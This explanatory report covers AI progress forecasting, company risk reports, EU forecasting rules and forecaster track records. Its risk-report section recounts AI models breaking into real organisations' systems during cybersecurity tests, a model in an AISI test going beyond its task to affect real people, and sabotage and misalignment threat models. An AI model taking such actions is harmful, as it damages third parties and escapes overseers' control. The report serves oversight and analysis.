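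The November change is harder to judge. METR said that it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month. Raising a 4% probability to even 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24, and a rough estimate with such a wide range may not be that strong. One of the group's methods nevertheless treats the 1.7 as a known fact and keeps only the simulated futures that match it. But the group never fully trusted its model, so it could reasonably have started above 4%. Several simpler extrapolations, which don't all depend on METR's report, also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

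In hindsight, the moves towards later dates in 2025 look like the bigger mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The panel's small changes therefore look more like underreaction than steadiness. The finding also fits with the superforecasters having changed their forecasts more than the experts did when the institute repeated its question.

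Forecasters sometimes revise their views without any new evidence. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Averaging across a panel of hundreds can remove much of this variation, but in one person's series of forecasts it looks the same as a response to news.

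The November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, by which time the superhuman AI researcher should have arrived if the group is right and nobody has deliberately slowed development. But people could still disagree about whether it had arrived, because the definition depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and companies may never have to make that choice.

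## Risk reports by AI companies and forecasts under EU rules

Outside forecasters have to guess at much of what AI companies know about their unreleased models, incident logs and safeguards. Some companies publish judgements of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic has promised to do this regularly and to revisit its earlier judgements each time. It rates risks in words such as "very low", without probabilities, so readers can tell that a rating has changed but not by how much.

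### What Anthropic's policy requires

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significant extra risk. For each kind of catastrophe it tracks, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, gives evidence of what the models can do and tend to do, lists the safeguards, and rates the remaining risk. It then explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

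Two events trigger an update between reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must explain how the model changes the analysis. If it decides that an internal model poses significant extra risk, it must do the same within 30 days. Version 3.0 set no deadline in days for released models, and people soon disagreed about when the explanation was due. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its deadline for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations.

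Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed from what it described last time, and reconsider past decisions to use new models internally in light of anything it has learned since.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, then get a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so if it underestimates a model, the policy won't require the review most likely to catch the mistake. In April Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review.

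No rating automatically stops the company's work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Now the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

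### How the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four risks. It called the risk from automated research, which could speed up technology dangerously, "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by AI models and of small groups making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated new kinds of these weapons, potentially far worse than COVID-19, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

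Sabotage here means an AI tampering with an organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering safety research results. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, say from 2% to 3%. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating of this risk. Anthropic has since published others, including one for Mythos Preview in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

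| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" or "very low", depending on the version |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |

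The June entry comes from the models' system card, the document that accompanies a release. In one version Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains that risk is low", and in another the same sentence has "very low". Someone who saved only the "low" version would date the increase to June instead of August.

In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the August change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts to share with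 METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth break-in happened in January 2026. When Anthropic rated the risk in February, it already had evidence that might have changed the rating, but nobody had noticed that evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate set of incidents on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

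These incidents are evidence about the company as well as its models. The argument for a low rating assumes, in part, that monitoring would catch a model that misbehaved. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins only through a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic gave uncertainty as its reason, not a finding that its models had become more dangerous, but uncertainty alone can raise a small probability. Suppose the company's best guess is 0.1%, and it then realises there is a 10% chance that its picture of the models is badly wrong and the true figure is 5%. Its estimate should rise to

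90% × 0.1% + 10% × 5% = 0.59%

An error in the other direction could lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so allowing for error in a very small estimate mostly raises it.

The February and August ratings also cover slightly different threats. The February category included innocent mistakes by AI models in high-stakes situations. By August Anthropic had renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Mowshowitz points out that it now excludes such mistakes. A narrower category should have a lower risk, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much the company's view changed.

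### An argument that multiplies words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds the misalignment rating from eight claims. They include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. The structure is that of a risk model. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

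probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic states these factors in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Combining the evidence for a single claim is difficult for the same reason. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" for unnoticed, widespread misalignment with four lines of evidence, two of which make it "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, for someone who started at 50%, each "unlikely" line alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 35%. If the four lines are independent, together they lower it to 1.8%. If they all rest on the same tests, it stays near 20%. The conclusion depends on how much the evidence overlaps, which the verbal ratings don't show.

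Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating but disputes some of the steps. Anthropic claims that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm even from widespread misalignment that it has missed, but he replies that the safeguards have probably missed it too. He also doubts that Anthropic can rule out other dangers by ruling out the eight routes to catastrophe it lists. Anthropic designed its defences with those routes in mind, so the routes are a poor sample of what might surprise it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic set out its reasoning on the other threats less formally than its reasoning on misalignment.

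Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, is harder to assess than earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer measure improvements in its models.

### An unnoticed gap in the biological safeguards

In February Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous biological requests in real time among the main protections on its strongest models. It later found that it had run conversations with contractors without these filters for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. In August the company revised its estimate of the February risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

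Anthropic had been wrong about its own safeguards. Its models were no better at biology than it had thought, so no capability test could have revealed the error. The 133 million exchanges measure exposure rather than harm, and paid contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public. But if even one exchange in ten million had been a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such attempts.

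A rating that assumes every safeguard is working will be too low on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an important filter is off without anyone knowing, and that the risk is ten times higher when it is off. The overall risk is then 1.9 times what it would be if the filter were certainly on. After finding one gap that lasted most of a year, Anthropic should also raise its estimate of the chance of others.

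The policy's requirement to look back worked as intended here. Anthropic published an embarrassing correction disclosing that the February rating rested on a false assumption, which outsiders might otherwise never have learned. Mowshowitz had expected little from the reports but changed his mind because they contained so much that the company could have withheld.

### METR's reviews of the evidence on automated research

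In February Anthropic based its "very low" rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the research itself, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument.

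Even if all 16 people in a random sample say no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. The answers are also opinions about the model, not measurements of what it can do.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because, after the model's release, its own tests found the model incapable of such research and nobody publicly reported the automation of any important field. A rating can be right even if the argument for it is poor, but a company that relies on poor arguments has no reason to expect its next rating to be right. METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take account of changes that Anthropic planned to make to the published text.

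METR had much more access when it examined the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, one step above February's "very low". But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In February that threshold was an AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity. The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. By August the company had revised the threshold again. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That rate is close to the original threshold.

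The terms of a review affect how much readers can learn from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The November terms are much better for readers, because a veto can make the published record misleadingly favourable even if the company uses it only once.

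### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, not how likely a catastrophe is. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

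A company can act on such thresholds without estimating a probability. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. However, "cannot rule out" could mean a 2% or a 60% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI aimed to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare safeguards, but it set no format for the forecasts.

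The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, which give it time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google thought it possible that revisions in the next few months would reach the critical level. This forecast has a rough deadline, but "possible" is too vague to score. The company's researchers had gone further in 2024 by hiring professional forecasters to predict when future models would pass their tests of dangerous abilities.

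### The EU's request for timelines

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to make forecasts. Signing is a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Each company must divide every major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current models have not reached. Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

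A company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance that its models will exceed their current tier for cyberattacks by the end of June 2027, 50% by the end of that year and 85% by the end of 2028. If a model exceeds the tier in March 2027, all three forecasts resolve as "yes", with an average Brier score of 0.30. That is worse than the 0.25 the company would have got for saying 50% each time, and a sign that it may be underestimating its progress.

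These estimates can be checked within a few years because they concern what models can do, rather than whether a catastrophe will happen. But the company defines each tier, runs the tests and decides when to train the next model, so it has considerable influence over whether its estimate proves correct. Predicting a late date also makes its current safeguards look sufficient for longer. Companies give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the dates.

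The code allows companies to draw on forecasts made jointly with others. In March 2026 a taskforce of its signatories discussed pooling anonymous forecasts, perhaps twice a year. Anonymity would make companies more willing to take part, since forecasting when a new ability will arrive can reveal when a company expects to finish its next model. It would also prevent readers from learning which companies forecast well, though the organisers could keep a private record of accuracy and weight the answers accordingly. The companies would also need common tiers, because averaging OpenAI's date for its Critical threshold with Google's date for a Critical Capability Level would combine answers to different questions.

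Under the code, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the risk as a percentage, a score or a word such as "moderate".

### Words against numbers

Critics of verbal ratings object that "very low" could mean 0.01% or 1%. A change from "very low" to "low" could likewise mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.9% to 1.1%. This ambiguity also weakens outside review, because METR could agree with Anthropic that a risk is very low even if their estimates differed by a factor of 100. The ratings also don't come with a time period, so readers can't tell whether they cover the next six months or the whole time a model is in use.

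Readers have long disagreed about what such words mean. In 1951 US intelligence analysts described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35, but found that an official who had read it assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

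Defining the words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), volunteers interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. Many gave figures closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could consult the definitions. Their figures were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would not distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of nearly 1%.

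Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, also found that people attach higher probabilities to the same probability phrase when it describes a more severe event. Some readers may therefore take "low" to mean a higher chance when it refers to a global catastrophe than when it refers to a software fault.

Those who prefer to rate risk in words reply that a number would look more precise than the evidence justifies. This worry is reasonable. Anthropic's February rating for automated research drew on a survey of 16 people, and nobody could tell from such a survey whether the risk was 0.03% or 0.3%. Journalists may also repeat a number without its conditions, as happened with Christiano's 10%.

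Vague language can discard information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that common verbal expressions represent. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, which shows that forecasts can be usefully precise even when they rest mostly on judgment. Most of the questions concerned events far more likely than an AI catastrophe, however, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%.

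Anthropic already makes some dated predictions about its own safety work and states its confidence in words. In February it had "moderate confidence" that by 1 January 2027 it could find ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It met the goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). If "moderate" meant 60%, the prediction's Brier score is 0.16, and if it meant 90%, the score is 0.01. Goals like this would be an easy place to start using numerical probabilities, because they resolve quickly and a wrong forecast does little harm.

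A company could publish a wide range for the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period, such as 0.01% to 1% over the next six months. Such a range would avoid claiming precision the company lacks while still ruling out 5%. If the company later revised the range to 0.1% to 3%, readers could see roughly how much its view had changed, and a reviewer who thought the risk was 10% would have a definite estimate to dispute.

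## Whether structured methods make technology forecasts more accurate

Training, teamwork, careful averaging and attention to track records seem to make forecasts of world politics more accurate. There is less evidence that they improve technology forecasts, and the forecasters with the best records have been among the least accurate on AI progress.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA started a contest in which five university-based teams predicted world events such as elections, wars and currency crises. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working, so that differences in accuracy could be traced to the method rather than the people. According to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project's combined forecasts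 beat the simple average of a separate control group's forecasts by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

Some volunteers took the project's short training in base rates and updating. Welton Chang and colleagues analysed all four years of the project in a 2016 paper, *Developing expert political judgment*. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

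Other volunteers joined small online teams, where they shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning before giving their own probabilities. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the first year teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. That figure overstates the benefit of discussion, because averaging the forecasts of people who never meet also improves accuracy. Ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than such an average.

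A gain of 10% is useful but modest. Untrained forecasters typically scored 0.36 on the project's scale of 0 to 2, which is the score a person would get on a yes-or-no question by giving a 58% probability to the outcome that happens. A 10% better score would require giving that outcome 60%.

Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. About 70% of these superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later, far more than expected by chance. But everyone who qualified joined an elite team, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed where they were. Without one, we can't tell how much of the superforecasters' later accuracy came from their own skill and how much from better colleagues or the pride of being chosen.

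### Making an average more extreme

In another experiment, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events over two seasons, either by trading in prediction markets or by stating probabilities alone or in teams. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. Team forecasts became more accurate than market prices only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, usually by moving it away from 50%.

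The last adjustment is needed because an average tends to be too cautious. If ten people have each found a different reason to expect an event, and each says 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. A common correction replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1 that researchers choose by fitting it to resolved questions. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

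An analyst who borrowed the same setting from geopolitics for an AI catastrophe would cut a 1% estimate to 0.01%, with no resolved questions at that level of probability to justify the change. The correction is also too strong when forecasters share the same information, and AI forecasters tend to read the same test results and each other's posts.

Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, and few were about technology. The project also offers only limited evidence that superforecasters beat specialists. They are often said to have been 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by the research firm Arb, points out that this figure compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a thinly traded prediction market among analysts. The project's own prediction market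 did about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the difference came from how the forecasts were combined.

### Checking old technology forecasts

Researchers have mostly studied technology forecasting by collecting old predictions and checking whether they came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for a 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributes the higher rate in those fields to long, steady trends in cost and performance.

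Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, though a hit rate below 50% looks poor for events they called "very likely". It is also hard to tell how difficult their list was, because a prediction that computers will get faster counts as much as one that names a surprising invention.

Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a larger collection of forecasts in their 2013 paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters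 were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate for information technology than for weapons and other physical systems. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was more doubtful a year later in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Few of the old forecasts that researchers have studied were precise, and even fewer included probabilities, so the people scoring them have to interpret them years later, already knowing what happened.

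In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' probability ranges for the future cost of energy technologies with ranges from simple statistical models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models did better overall, though nearly all the forecasts underestimated how far costs would fall.

Old predictions about AI are the least informative. For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. These patterns are a reason to distrust the dates, but they don't show which of the later ones will turn out to be right.

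### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that avoided several of these problems. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, gave probabilities on precisely worded questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. The institute paid for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. On questions that would take decades to resolve, it paid people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

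The totals in the last two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI figures are medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, and come from an overview that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
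| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times as high before the assumption and still six times as high after it. (The wording differed slightly, since the second question asked about extinction in general.)

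The experts were a skewed sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who spend months debating global catastrophe may be unusually inclined to think it likely.

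The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

Some participants blamed the format for the continued disagreement. They argued in comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and knew most of their dozen or so teammates only by username. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's 2023 debate between people worried about AI and sceptics was smaller and more intensive, and it barely narrowed the gap either. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that he saw no evidence the two sides would have agreed even after 1,000 hours of debate (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think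 about existential risks*).

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants searched for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when the outcome would come too late to show they were wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. Bias isn't the only possible explanation for the difference between their near-term and long-term forecasts. Someone who believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses people and very dangerous afterwards can consistently agree with a sceptic about the near future.

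The wording of a question could affect forecasts more than months of debate. When the organisers surveyed the public, they asked one group for the risk of extinction as a percentage and another for odds, and gave each group different examples of familiar risks. The median was 5% in the first group and about 1 in 15 million in the second. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by wording, but nobody tested them in the same way.

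### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

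The groups tied overall but differed widely on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
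| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four outcomes was between two and four times as probable under the experts' forecasts. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four reflected language models improving faster than expected. The evidence that the experts understood AI better is therefore much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios. The experts also did poorly, giving what happened an average probability of only about one in four.

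Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. A panel that relies on either group therefore takes on that group's general attitude to technological change along with its knowledge or skill.

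The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. The difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters was much smaller.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecasts probably did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe scores well until one happens, so its good score is no reason to use it for catastrophic risks.

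Both groups outperformed a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The tournament can't show how much of that gap came from skill rather than months of paid work on the questions.

The institute had also hoped that people's accuracy about 2024 would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is unsurprising if worried and unworried people made similar forecasts for the first few years, because their scores would then be similar too. Scoring people only on the AI questions would favour the more worried group, but there were few of these questions, and most depended on the same trend.

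Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which partly excuses its participants for expecting slow progress. Later forecasters had less excuse but also underestimated it. Todd, who joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic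 together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

AI researchers' forecasts could be even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%.

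These errors don't mean that every forecast of AI should be higher. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Todd's explanation for his own errors complicates the case for extrapolating trends. In early 2025 he could see a slow trend going back years and a faster one that had started in 2024. He didn't know which would continue, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between them. The faster trend continued. An analyst who plans to extrapolate a trend therefore also needs to specify which years to use and what would make them switch to a different trend.

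### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make structured forecasting much cheaper if they are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which regularly issues 500 questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict deaths. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

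In the autumn of 2025, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. On 16 July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up. The best came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also indistinguishable from superforecasters in the test.

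The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The test did not find a difference, but that does not show that none exists. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Even this change came sooner than forecasters expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, superforecasters this time gave the earliest median forecast. They expected AI to beat their score by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters also said the milestone would mean little, because the test favours systems that can look up a lot of data and gives them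 many attempts.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms of the July announcement are specific. Besides the age of the human forecasts, it points out that the AI systems answered different questions from the humans, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, without the teamwork that improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. AI systems may also have copied market prices. The benchmark gives forecasters a recent price for each market question, and one model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

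In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested the last point on 423,396 forecasts, converting performance on market questions to the benchmark's index. On that index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
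| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models were hardly more accurate than a coin flip without the market price, and would have done better to repeat the price when they were given it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. A few of 527 entries will look good by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests, after which none was significantly more accurate than the market. The comparison is strict because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. About a quarter of the systems on the public leaderboard scored higher than they would have by copying the older price.

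Without the correction, two entries beat the market: the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi (p = 0.004). Dominus defends using the uncorrected figures because, it argues, other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for doing well on many of the same questions.

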